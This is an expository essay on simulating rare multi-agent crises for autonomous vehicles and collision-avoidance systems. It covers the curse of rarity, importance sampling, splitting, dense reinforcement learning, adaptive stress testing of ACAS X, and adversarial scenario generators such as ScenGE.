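# Simulating rare crises between AI agents when deployment data are missing

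## What is missing, and what must a simulation supply?

Crisis simulation means building an artificial setting in which several decision-makers interact, so that researchers can study a harmful event that almost never happens in real life. The decision-makers may be drivers, trading programs, governments or AI agents. A *multi-agent crisis* is a rare, harmful event that arises from the interaction of several decision-makers rather than from the conduct of one alone. Developers mostly improve automated systems through *deployment feedback*, which is what they learn from a system's real use, including its failures. They get almost no such feedback on multi-agent crises, so simulation has to substitute for it.

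Two driverless taxis from rival companies make a simple case. In October 2026 Tesla released a video in which a Waymo car turns right more widely than usual and comes partly into the lane of a Tesla robotaxi. The Tesla stops and the Waymo drives on. The footage, which Infobae's *En video* (2026) describes, belongs to Tesla's publicity for its safety record, so it is no surprise that the encounter ends well. Now suppose that one such meeting in a million ends badly. The Tesla's software predicts that the Waymo will swing back into its own lane, and the car keeps going. The Waymo's software detects an approaching car and stops where it is, half across the line. Either response would be sensible if the other car had behaved as predicted, but together they produce a collision. (The failure and its rate are both hypothetical.)

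Engineers fix most faults by observing them, repairing them and redeploying the system, and this often works. Floodwater washed a Waymo off a road in San Antonio in 2026. The company recalled vehicles in May and said by October that it had fixed the issues, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled over a hundred vehicles in July after one drove into an active emergency because the software had failed to identify smoke, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. Minor collisions are even more common. Waymo reported 219 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), and more than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injuries. Engineers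 can study events like these to look for a cause and check whether a fix has worked.

Until a collision happens, the companies have only records of successful turns to study. If the two fleets meet in this way a thousand times a day, the expected wait for a collision is a thousand days, or nearly three years, and there is a 37% chance that a million meetings will pass without one. If one company changes its software after a collision, another million meetings without a collision would be weak evidence that the change had worked, because there would be a 37% chance of that even if the change did nothing.

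A failure that is rare per meeting may not stay rare per year as fleets grow. Texas Public Radio reported that Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November. If meetings between two fleets rise in proportion to the size of each, Tesla's growth alone would shorten the wait in the example from a thousand days to about a month. A small deployment can run for years without a fault that appears soon after the fleet expands.

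Automated cars already get in each other's way. Landymore's *Bumper to Bumper* reports that two Waymos ran into each other in a San Francisco dead end while a third waited behind them. In Austin, a Waymo and a Zoox met head-on in a street narrowed by parked cars. The Zoox crept backwards until a parked car blocked it, and the Waymo kept closing in although it had room to pass, according to 世界新聞網's *誰會讓路？*, a report in Chinese on a bystander's video. One guess among viewers was that the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for its rear and treated it as a car to follow. Developers can learn something from such encounters about slow muddles in narrow streets, but it is much less clear whether they can learn anything about a collision at speed.

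### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, named the problem and formalized it mathematically. The "curse of rarity" means that dangerous events are so improbable, among the huge number of situations a vehicle can meet, that most available data contain very little information about them. More driving helps only slowly because each extra hour consists mainly of common scenarios, a point *Dash2Sim* (2026) makes about the cost of collecting rare ones. The problem also gets worse as systems become safer, because they have fewer dangerous encounters and so produce less of the data that could improve their safety further.

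Their main result concerns the training of neural networks. Engineers train a network by repeatedly estimating a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters to improve its performance. Each estimate is an average over a batch of data. Ordinary driving may contribute nothing to that average in the long run but still add noise to every batch, which obscures the contribution of the few dangerous moments. Liu and Feng compare an estimate that uses every data point with one that sets the contribution of the ordinary data to zero. Both are correct on average, but if only one data point in a million comes from a dangerous moment, the estimate that uses everything has at least a million times the variance. Variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so a developer who leaves the ordinary driving in would need about a million times as much data for an equally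 steady estimate.

The proof assumes that the contributions of ordinary data cancel out exactly, and that the squared size of a data point's contribution does not depend on whether the moment is dangerous. Liu and Feng think the second assumption holds roughly at the start of training, when the parameters are still random, and they regard neither as strictly necessary in practice. The factor of a million is therefore a bound for an idealised learner, not a measurement of any company's cars. It also assumes that someone can identify the dangerous moments, which Liu and Feng admit is not trivial. Filtering also creates no new data, so if a fleet's records contain no bad turn, the filtered estimate for bad turns is exactly zero, however many miles the fleet has driven.

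The mileage needed depends on the question. Liu and Feng say that evaluating a vehicle's safety through road driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, which they call impractical. According to Infobae, Waymo had passed 271 million miles by June 2026. Deployment has begun to supply the missing data on a single fleet's everyday crash rate, but not on encounters between two fleets, because only a small fraction of those miles were driven near another company's robotaxi.

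Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, attributes the difficulty instead to the number of different things that can go wrong. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary vehicles that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise, so a billion miles of testing will show each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers will fix them all. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each of which appears once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing will reveal only 1% of them, and fixing all of those will increase the distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles. The figures are illustrative, and nobody knows which vehicle is closer to a real one.

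Liu and Feng say that whether the distribution is long-tailed is not essential to the issue. That seems right for their question of how much a learner can extract from data about one rare class of event, but wrong for the process of observing failures and repairing them. In Koopman's arithmetic, two vehicles have the same overall rate of surprises, but one vehicle's surprises are spread over many more kinds. Observing and repairing barely helps that vehicle, while it greatly helps the other. Interaction between agents presumably adds more kinds of surprise, since every pair of software versions can fail in its own way.

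Attempts to fix a well-known fault can also fail. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, cites a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymos to stop for school buses. He suspects that unwanted behavior is hard to remove from software that learns the whole driving task in one piece, though he calls this speculation.

### The parts of a simulation

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sets out a scheme for testing vehicles and aircraft that other fields can use with small changes. The *system under test* is the vehicle, trading program or AI agent whose behaviour the simulation is meant to test. It interacts with *simulated counterparts*, which are modelled drivers, traders, states or AI agents. In the example of the bad turn, the system under test is the Tesla's driving software and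 the simulated counterpart is a model of the Waymo.

A simulation run starts from a sequence of disturbances, x, which covers everything the surroundings do to the system, including how widely the Waymo turns, when it stops and how wet the road is. A function f turns x into a sequence of states, such as the positions of both cars at each instant. A safety property ψ (psi) rules out the bad event, for instance by requiring that the gap between the cars never reaches zero. Each x has a likelihood p(x), which researchers estimate from expert judgement or data. These likelihoods make up the *base distribution*, the simulator's model of how often each situation and each action by the counterparts occurs in ordinary life.

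*Simulation realism* is how closely the simulated situations and behaviour match real ones in the respects that matter to the conclusion. The modelled Waymo must be as ready as the real one to stop halfway across a line. If it never does, no number of runs will produce the collision, even if the physics is accurate. Its colour is irrelevant to a test of braking unless the test includes the cameras. Liu and Feng warn that an inaccurate simulation can lead developers to overestimate or underestimate a vehicle's safety. This risk is especially serious in a multi-agent crisis, because the other agent's behaviour is half of the cause. The scheme of Corso and colleagues also varies only the disturbances and holds the system and its environment fixed. Real companies keep updating their software, so a result about two particular versions soon goes out of date.

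### Finding, estimating, rehearsing

People give simulations three different jobs, and evidence that is ample for one can be worthless for another.

Finding a failure, which Corso and colleagues call falsification, means producing at least one x for which f(x) violates ψ. This requires relatively little evidence, since one example is enough if the system under test responds in the simulation as it would on the road and a real counterpart could make the simulated counterpart's moves. The base distribution matters only if the researcher wants the most likely failure and must rank the candidates. A search that finds no failure proves much less, and confidence that none exists grows only with the share of possible disturbances explored. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that such methods tend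 to settle on one failure and leave the others unexplored, so even a successful search can mislead researchers about the range of dangers.

Estimating a rate means adding up the probability of every x that ends in failure:

P(fail) = E[1{f(x) violates ψ}]

The term in braces is 1 for a failed run and 0 for any other, and E is the average over the base distribution. Regulators and companies need this failure rate when they decide whether to accept a system. Estimating it takes far more than one good example, because the base distribution has to be right exactly where real data are scarcest. If the modelled Waymo stops across the line ten times too often, the estimated collision rate will be about ten times too high, even if every simulated collision looks real. The estimate also requires either a very large number of runs or importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than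 they occur and weights each result to recover the original rate.

Rehearsal, or training, puts people or machines through a crisis so that they respond better to the next one. The evidence must show that the improvement carries over outside the simulation. Realistic frequencies matter less than realistic reactions, because the simulated counterparts must respond plausibly to whatever the trainee tries, including moves that nobody has made before. Frequencies still matter, since a vehicle trained only on collisions could learn to brake at everything, and needless braking can injure people. A TechCrunch investigation, summarised by Engadget, found that sudden stops, often for phantom debris, were the most common cause of injury among people testing driverless cars. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that training also needs near misses, in which the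 vehicle responds correctly.

Rehearsal is the hardest of the three jobs to check. The decisive test would compare how those who had rehearsed and those who had not performed in a real crisis, but rehearsal is needed because real crises are rare. Researchers usually have to test trainees in new simulated crises instead. Success there shows that trainees have learned the simulation, but not that they would do better in a real crisis.

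The same simulated crashes can serve several purposes, so developers have an incentive to reuse them. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026), which works backwards in time from a collision to a physically feasible lead-up, lists both training and validation as uses for the scenarios it generates. Physical feasibility helps a great deal in finding failures, but it doesn't establish how often they occur.

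### Known and unprecedented crises

Some crises are rare but of a known kind. Cars have long collided at turns, and researchers have records of how such collisions unfold, even if none involves these two companies. Other crises have never occurred. No two nuclear-armed states have exchanged nuclear strikes, so researchers have no record to check a simulated exchange against, and any estimate of its probability depends entirely on the modeller's assumptions.

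The boundary is less sharp than it looks, because many novel situations consist of familiar parts. Koopman gives the example of a person holding a pole with a stop sign on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and go on. If a construction worker is carrying it, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but may lack this combination. A simulator that contains the parts can combine them in ways nobody has recorded, and so simulate some crises before they happen.

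A simulator cannot produce a crisis whose parts it lacks. Koopman noted in 2018 that simulation "only tests things you have thought of", and *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about the internal models that machines use to predict the future: a model may entirely omit the development that matters, and adjusting probabilities will not add it. This is a stronger limit than the curse of rarity, because more runs help with an event that the simulator produces one time in a million but not with one that it cannot produce.

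The lack of precedent affects the three jobs differently. Finding a failure is still useful, even if that path to disaster has never occurred. People can also still rehearse, though without a real case to check whether the lesson was a good one. Estimating a rate suffers most, because the resulting number describes the model rather than the world. Koopman's advice to robotaxi companies fits this pattern. He urges them to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes they have not yet experienced, and for a power cut that leaves many cars needing human help at the same time, without waiting for anyone to estimate the odds.

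Driving researchers mostly find failures and estimate their rate, because there is enough data on ordinary traffic to estimate the base distribution at least roughly. Financial market researchers build artificial exchanges full of simple trading agents, mostly to find failures, meaning sets of trading rules and conditions that end in a crash. Wargames, in which players decide for the opposing sides of a conflict and face the consequences in the game, are mostly rehearsals, often for crises with few or no precedents.

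## How can a rare crash be made common and its rate still measured?

With importance sampling, a tester can make a simulated driver do something dangerous in every second run, as long as the tester gives each resulting crash correspondingly less weight.

If P(x) is the probability of a run x under the base distribution, and 1{x crashes} again picks out the failed runs, the crash rate is a sum over all possible runs:

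P(crash) = Σ P(x) · 1{x crashes}

Now choose another distribution, q, under which dangerous runs are common, and multiply and divide each term by q(x):

P(crash) = Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · 1{x crashes}

The sum has the same value, but it is now an average over runs drawn from q. So the tester draws n runs from q, gives each crash the weight w(x) = P(x)/q(x), adds up the weights and divides by n. This works as long as q gives nonzero probability to every run that could crash under P.

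Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in 1 of 100,000 encounters, and 1 in 10 of these cut-ins causes a crash. The crash rate is then one in a million encounters. The tester wants a relative standard error of 10%, meaning the typical error of the estimate is a tenth of the crash rate. For an event of probability p, the relative standard error after n runs is √((1 − p)/(pn)), so plain simulation needs about 100 million runs, of which about 100 will end in a crash.

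If the tester forces a cut-in in half the runs, 1 run in 20 ends in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimated crash rate is a twentieth of 0.00002, or one in a million, which is the correct rate. Since all the crashes have the same weight, the same formula gives the error, now with p = 1/20, and about 1,900 runs, containing about 95 crashes, are enough. The tester needs roughly a hundred crashes with or without forced cut-ins, but forcing them produces those crashes in far fewer runs.

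Forcing a cut-in in every run would reduce the number of runs needed to 900, but the tester would learn nothing about crashes with other causes. The half-and-half design is also likely to miss such crashes. Suppose an unknown fault causes one more crash per million encounters, without any cut-in, making the true rate two in a million. The 950 ordinary runs have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such a crash. Although the rates reported by many testers would average exactly to the true rate, nearly every tester would report half of it, with a misleadingly small estimated error. About one in a thousand would see the extra crash, give it a weight of 2, and report a rate some 500 times too high.

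### Unstable weights

In the example a single decision separates a dangerous run from an ordinary one. Real encounters contain many decisions. If s_k is the traffic situation at step k, and u_k is what the other drivers do in it, the weight of a run is a product over all the steps:

w(x) = Π P(u_k | s_k) / q(u_k | s_k)

Small changes to the odds of each action can greatly change a run's weight, because the factors for each choice multiply. For example, the drivers of eight cars might each choose between two equally likely actions ten times a second, and a tester might shift the odds from 50:50 to 60:40. Each choice then contributes a factor of 0.83 or 1.25 to the weight, and ten seconds of driving contain 800 such factors. The weights still average exactly 1 over all possible runs, but a typical run has a weight of about one ten-millionth, and the average depends on a few rare runs with enormous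 weights. A tester who makes several thousand runs will probably see none of these rare runs and report far too low a rate, though the estimate will jump if one does turn up.

Liu and Feng say that this kind of variance is why many methods handle only short stretches of driving with few vehicles.

### Splitting

Splitting needs no weights. The tester keeps the base distribution unchanged and divides the rare event into stages that are not rare. Suppose the gap between two cars is a good measure of danger. The tester chooses a series of shrinking gaps so that a run that reaches one has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the next. With six such stages, the last being a gap of zero, the probability of a crash is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

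The tester starts with a batch of ordinary runs and keeps those that reach the first gap, about a tenth of them. The simulator copies each of these runs from that point and continues the copies with fresh random choices. About a tenth of the copies reach the second gap, and the tester repeats the process with those. Multiplying the fractions observed at the six stages gives an estimate of the crash rate. If the stages were independent, 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in all, would give a relative standard error of 10%.

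Subset simulation applies the same idea to the inputs of a run. It makes small random changes to the inputs of a dangerous run and keeps a changed version only if it still reaches the required gap and passes an acceptance rule that preserves the proportions of the base distribution. This works even if all the randomness enters at the start of the run, in which case continuing a copy would only repeat the original.

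Copies of one run resemble each other, so the real error is larger than the calculated error. Splitting also needs a measure of danger that rises gradually before the crash. If the cut-in in the example is a single sudden decision, no earlier stage leads up to it, and the tester still needs about ten million plain runs to collect a hundred cut-ins. Splitting is therefore much better suited to a driver who drifts slowly out of lane than to one who swerves. To copy a run halfway through, the tester must also be able to save and restart both the simulator and the system under test, which is impossible with a real car on a track.

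### From lane changes to whole drives

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) at the University of Michigan kept importance sampling but looked for a better q. Their paper, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, studies a slower car that moves into the lane in front of an automated one. Recordings of ordinary driving gave them 403,581 lane changes, and in about 174,000 of these the gap was closing. They described each one by three numbers: the speed of the car changing lanes, the gap, and the time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to touch if neither changed speed. With so few numbers, the weights are unlikely to become unstable.

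The ideal q produces only crashes, in the same proportions as in ordinary traffic. Every crash then has the same weight, equal to the crash rate, so a single run gives the exact rate. But constructing this q requires already knowing the crash rate, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with the cross-entropy method, an iterative search. They simulated 500 lane changes, noted which ones ended in a crash, shifted q towards those, and repeated the process.

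For conflicts, in which the automated car came too close without crashing, the search mainly shortened the gaps. For crashes, it mainly shortened the time to collision, because this triggers the simulated car's emergency brake. A good q therefore depends partly on the system under test, and may be inefficient for a different car.

Zhao and colleagues reported that 4,020 simulated miles gave the crash rate as precisely as 47.1 million miles of ordinary driving. Much of this reduction came from skipping the road between closing lane changes, which occurred only once every 7.6 miles on average, rather than from importance sampling. For conflicts, they reported that the number of simulated lane changes fell from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16, while the mileage fell by a factor of 2,770.

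A whole drive through traffic takes more than three numbers to describe. In 2021 Feng and colleagues proposed leaving nearly all of the drive untouched and interfering only at a few moments. Wherever the tester does not interfere, q equals P and the factor in the weight is exactly 1. If the tester shifts the odds to 60:40 in only five of the 800 choices, the weight always stays between 0.4 and 3.1. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) write in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that the 2021 method solved the problem of many variables in theory. In practice it relied on handcrafted rules for when and how to interfere, which restricted the traffic it could handle.

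### Dense reinforcement learning

The 2023 method replaces part of those rules with a neural network. The simulated counterparts almost always drive normally. At certain moments, the counterpart that poses the greatest danger may make a dangerous manoeuvre, and the network outputs only the probability that it does.

Such a network learns by trial and error, so it suffers from the curse of rarity. Feng and colleagues therefore remove the *uncritical states*, situations where no action by the counterparts would change the expected outcome. In practice, they identify these states with a rough estimate of the crash risk over a short period, such as the next second. They then join the critical states together, so that the outcome of a run feeds back directly to the decisions that affected it.

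One of the simulated crashes shows why this helps. A car cuts in from the right and the automated car brakes. After 2.8 seconds, a car behind it on the right changes lanes and causes a crash. Removing the 28 uncritical time steps in between puts the cut-in right next to the lane change it made possible, so the network can learn the connection more easily.

The researchers first tried the technique on a simpler task, which was to cause as many crashes as possible regardless of how often those crashes would really occur. The reward was 20 for a crash and 0 for anything else. Removing uncritical states eliminated 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the steps made no progress.

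Measuring a rate requires a different reward, because frequent crashes are of little use if their weights vary wildly. For a run x the reward is

r(x) = −1{x crashes} · w_π(x) · w_b(x)

Here w_π is the run's weight under the q the network is learning, and w_b is its weight under a fixed distribution from which the training runs are drawn. A run without a crash scores zero. The average reward is minus the mean squared weight of the crashes, and this mean square is the only part of the estimate's variance that depends on q. The largest penalties come from crashes that occur in ordinary traffic but almost never under the network's q, and training reduces these penalties by making those crashes more probable under q.

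The training runs come from a fixed distribution. If the network generated them itself, it could stop producing some difficult kind of crash, never receive the penalty, and appear to improve. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. They instead collected training runs with a constant 1% probability of the dangerous manoeuvre.

The main comparison used 400-metre drives on a simulated two-lane highway. The target was a 90% confidence interval extending no more than 30% of the crash rate to either side. Plain simulation needed 190 million tests, while the trained counterparts needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. In ordinary traffic, one test in 6.3 million ended in a crash (1.58 × 10⁻⁷), compared with one in 312 (3.21 × 10⁻³, before weighting) with the trained counterparts.

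Crashes were thus about 20,000 times as common, but the reduction in tests was only a tenth as large, because the crashes had unequal weights. With equal weights, about 9,300 tests would have been enough. The reduction was about 940-fold for 25-kilometre drives and 2,370-fold at a simulated German roundabout. These figures exclude the considerable amount of simulation needed to train the network.

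The team also tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a highway loop and on Mcity, the university's urban test track. The car drove on an empty road while a simulator tracked its position, moved virtual vehicles around it and sent their positions to the car by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The Lincoln responded to these virtual vehicles and could collide with them without damage. Because the software received their positions by radio, the experiments tested its driving decisions but not its ability to detect other vehicles.

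On the highway loop, the accelerated estimate took 156 tests to reach the precision that plain testing reaches in 25 million. At Mcity, it took 117 tests instead of 21 million. Even with acceleration, the detailed traffic model would have required around 10,000 laps, too many for an academic group, so the researchers used a simpler one. The track tests show that the method can work with a physical car, but they do not measure that car's crash rate among real drivers.

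### Results from 2025 and 2026

The Michigan group has since used the approach for a complete urban route. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,500 runs of a newer version of Autoware on a simulated Mcity course with roundabouts, traffic lights and an unprotected left turn. The runs used the open-source simulator that *TeraSim* (2025) describes, and each ended with a completed lap or a crash. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶. An earlier preprint, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), contains the same figure, so the two papers count as one result.

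A crash every 330 miles is not rare. Plain simulation could measure that rate to within 10% in roughly 33,000 miles, but it would need 33 million for a car as safe as a human driver. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well the method would perform on a car good enough to put on the road, which is where developers need it most.

The tests also exposed faults nobody had set out to find. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path around an entering car and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, so a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. In other runs, Autoware had the right of way but did not respond to aggressive drivers until they were in its path, which led to several crashes.

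### What "unbiased" means

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, by which they mean that the estimates have the same mathematical expectation as estimates from their own model of naturalistic driving. This claim compares two ways of using the same model, so it can be true even if the model is wrong about real driving.

Suppose real drivers cut in dangerously in 3 of 100,000 encounters, while the base distribution in the earlier example still has 1 in 100,000. The true crash rate is now three in a million, but the 1,900 runs will still give an estimate of about one in a million, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in a million. The estimate is a third of the true rate. A hundred times as many runs would make the interval ten times narrower but would not correct this error.

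This error is easy to correct once someone discovers it. The simulated crashes are still valid, and the tester only has to change their weight from 0.00002 to 0.00006. The tester can also reweight the same runs under several plausible base distributions to see how much the estimated rate changes. This takes almost no extra computation, and the resulting range would probably be more useful to a regulator than the statistical interval alone.

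Feng and colleagues argue that results from their model represent safety on the road because they built the model entirely from naturalistic driving data. At each step, the model gives every vehicle a distribution of manoeuvres consistent with what drivers did in two large datasets. This argument is good for ordinary driving, which is plentiful in the data, but much weaker for the seconds before a crash, which the data hardly contain. *Evaluation as Evolution*, a 2026 paper on generating dangerous scenarios, criticises rare-event simulation more broadly for commonly assuming simplified random models, which can make it less realistic.

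The Michigan researchers acknowledge part of the problem in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where they say that a model with realistic driving behaviour may still produce dangerous events at the wrong rate. They therefore add human error by giving each simulated driver some probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. An optimisation procedure adjusts the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crashes resembles the official statistics.

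With these errors, the simulation produces 2.93 crashes per million miles of human driving, against 3.00 in the Michigan records. Liu and colleagues adjusted the model to crash statistics, so this agreement is at least partly built in. It is some evidence that the model is faithful, but weaker than the confirmation they present it as. Different mixtures of inattention and misjudgement could produce the same totals and yet pose very different dangers to an automated car, so the model needs a separate check of whether its simulated drivers behave like real ones just before a crash.

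### Crises outside the model's range

Reweighting cannot account for an event to which the base distribution gives zero probability. Even if the tester thinks of the event and forces it, and it ends in a crash, the weight P(x)/q(x) is zero, so the crash adds nothing to the estimated rate.

The 2023 study leaves out some manoeuvres. A simulated driver has 33 possible actions: a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right, and 31 levels of acceleration. The hardest braking is 4 metres per second squared, but Zhao and colleagues assumed 10 for an emergency brake, so the model excludes a counterpart that brakes as hard as it can. Every lane change also finishes within one second, so no counterpart can stop halfway across a line, as the Waymo does in the hypothetical collision with the Tesla. Feng and colleagues say their framework can accommodate more realistic actions, and adding these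 two would presumably be simple.

Crises that need several unusual actions at once are harder to produce in simulation, even if the model contains each action. In the method of Liu and colleagues, only the most dangerous counterpart departs from ordinary behaviour at any one time. Suppose a crash requires two drivers to make independent 1-in-100,000 moves at the same moment. Ordinary traffic produces the combination once in 10 billion encounters. If the tester forces one of the moves in half the runs, the combination still appears only once in 200,000 runs. The estimate remains unbiased, but a few thousand runs will almost certainly not include the crash. Feng and colleagues consider it straightforward to control several counterparts at once, though each additional one adds more factors to the weight.

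The two drivers' moves may also not be independent. The base distribution multiplies the probabilities of what each driver does in a given traffic situation, which is reasonable for strangers who don't know what the other is thinking. But two robotaxis with the same software can make the same mistake at the same time. If a shared fault appears in both cars in 1 of 100,000 encounters, assuming independence gives a double-failure rate of 1 in 10 billion, which is 100,000 times too low.

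## What does a search for the worst case prove?

A tester who wants to find a failure, and does not need its rate, can stop sampling at random and look for one deliberately. *Adversarial scenario generation* is the search for situations or counterpart actions that make the system under test fail. Taken literally, the task is too easy. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, note that an oncoming car can always swerve into our lane at the last moment and cause a collision that we could not avoid. They therefore look for the failure that is most probable under the base distribution:

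maximise Π p(x_t | s_t), provided that the run ends in failure

Here s_t is the situation at step t, and p(x_t | s_t) is the probability of the disturbance x_t in that situation.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing turns this problem into a game for a learning algorithm. At each step the algorithm chooses a disturbance, the simulator moves to the next situation, and the algorithm receives a reward:

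- log p(x_t | s_t) at every step before the end;
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to one;
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the highest score is the most probable one. Suppose a driver can cause a crash either with one swerve, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, or with six small errors, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The swerve lowers the score by 11.5 points and the six errors lower it by 13.8, so the swerve scores higher.

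The bonus has to be large. Without it, a run that loses 5 points for improbable behaviour and misses by two metres would score −7, higher than both crashes. The miss distance gives the algorithm something to improve before it has found any failure.

Lee and colleagues used the method on ACAS X, a system that monitors nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS, and gave the researchers prototypes to test. A run counted as a failure if two aircraft came within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

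The base distribution came from an encounter model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from a large body of radar data covering the national airspace. The model supplied realistic starting positions for two aircraft and a probability for each action a pilot might ordinarily take next. Both aircraft carried ACAS X. The simulated pilots obeyed its first instruction perfectly after five seconds and any later instruction after three, and the search controlled the rest of their flying.

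The prototype was a compiled program that hid its internal state, so the researchers could not place it directly in a chosen situation. Instead, they controlled the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. A seed fixes every chance event in one step, and replaying the same sequence of seeds reproduces the same encounter.

The algorithm, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of the sequences it has tried. In each iteration it follows the branches that have scored best, with a bonus for those it has tried least. It then adds a new seed, finishes the encounter with random seeds, and uses the total score to update its estimate for every choice along the way. After 2,000 iterations it returns the best-scoring encounter it has found.

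### What the search found in ACAS X

In the two-aircraft tests, 18 of 100 searches found a near collision, while plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. The 18% is the search's success rate, not the probability of a near collision. In ordinary simulation based on the same encounter model, a later prototype had a near collision in about 1 of 5,700 encounters.

In one of the 18, ACAS X told the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the pilot began to climb from below, towards the other aircraft. ACAS X later reversed the instruction, but too late for the pilot to act on it. Neither pilot disobeyed, and the instruction would have been reasonable if the aircraft had not crossed before the pilot responded.

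The three-aircraft tests found near collisions in 25 of 100 searches. They placed the aircraft evenly around a circle, pointed at its centre, instead of using the radar model for starting positions. Aircraft with ACAS X exchange messages in pairs to settle which climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages from the other two normally stays level while they fly above and below it. In several encounters, all three aircraft received contradictory messages and the same instruction, so they kept closing without gaining any vertical separation.

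The ACAS X developers told the researchers that they already knew about this problem and were working on it. This is good evidence for the method, since the search found a real design fault without any information about how the system worked. The fault is also a clear case of a multi-agent crisis, because it does not exist with only two aircraft.

Other findings resulted partly from what the simulator left out. In some near collisions, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated vertically towards another as they were about to pass. Real pilots receive a traffic alert well before the first instruction, which makes such a blunder less likely, but the simulator did not include these alerts. Lee and colleagues therefore concluded that the cases were even rarer than their model predicted. They needed knowledge of real cockpits to recognise this, because the search does not show which failures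 depend on an omission.

The most probable single run may also belong to an uncommon kind of failure. Suppose one kind of crash can happen in only one way, with a probability of 10⁻⁹, and another can happen in a million ways, each with a probability of 10⁻¹². The search returns the first kind, although the second is a thousand times as common.

The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched 2,700 encounters for cases where only one of them failed. They found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS, which they considered somewhat reassuring because earlier simulations had also favoured ACAS X. However, each search returned its ten best runs, so many of these near collisions are variations on one another. They came from 10 and 22 distinct starting positions, respectively, which favours ACAS X more strongly, but these numbers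 are small.

### Adversarial drivers

Car researchers now have several ways to produce dangerous counterparts. In trajectory optimisation, a program starts from an ordinary drive and repeatedly shifts another vehicle's path to increase the danger. These small shifts make a conflict worse but are unlikely to create a new kind of conflict. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) surveys newer methods, including diffusion models and language models. A diffusion model learns from recorded traffic to turn random noise into a plausible sequence of driving actions, and researchers can then train it further to cause collisions. A language model can propose a threat in words, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck, for another program to simulate.

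*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes ScenGE, a system that combines a language model with trajectory optimisation. The language model uses traffic regulations, licence-test questions and typical pre-crash situations to generate one dangerous road user. An optimiser then adjusts the paths of four of the ten background cars so that they hide the danger or block the way out.

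The ScenGE tests used three driving programs, all trained by trial and error, in the open-source simulator CARLA, with 800 scenarios for each method. On average the programs crashed in 82.0% of ScenGE's scenarios, compared with 75.1% for ChatScene, an earlier method that also uses a language model, and between 40% and 49% for four other methods. The paper's headline improvement of 31.96% is ScenGE's lead, in percentage points, over the average of all five other methods, while its lead over ChatScene is 6.9 points. When the optimiser adjusted six background cars instead of four, the crash rate fell to 78.1%, perhaps because the visible disorder made the programs drive more cautiously.

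The team also recreated two of the scenarios on a closed road with a real automated vehicle, 15 times each. The vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from cover in 73.3% of the runs, and failed to change course for a scooter during a left turn in 60%. Thirty licensed drivers who watched videos of the simulated scenarios rated their plausibility at almost 4.8 out of 5 on average. These results support the claim that such threats could occur, but they do not show that a competent driver would have avoided them. A crash rate of 82% could therefore mean that the driving programs are poor or that many of the crashes were unavoidable.

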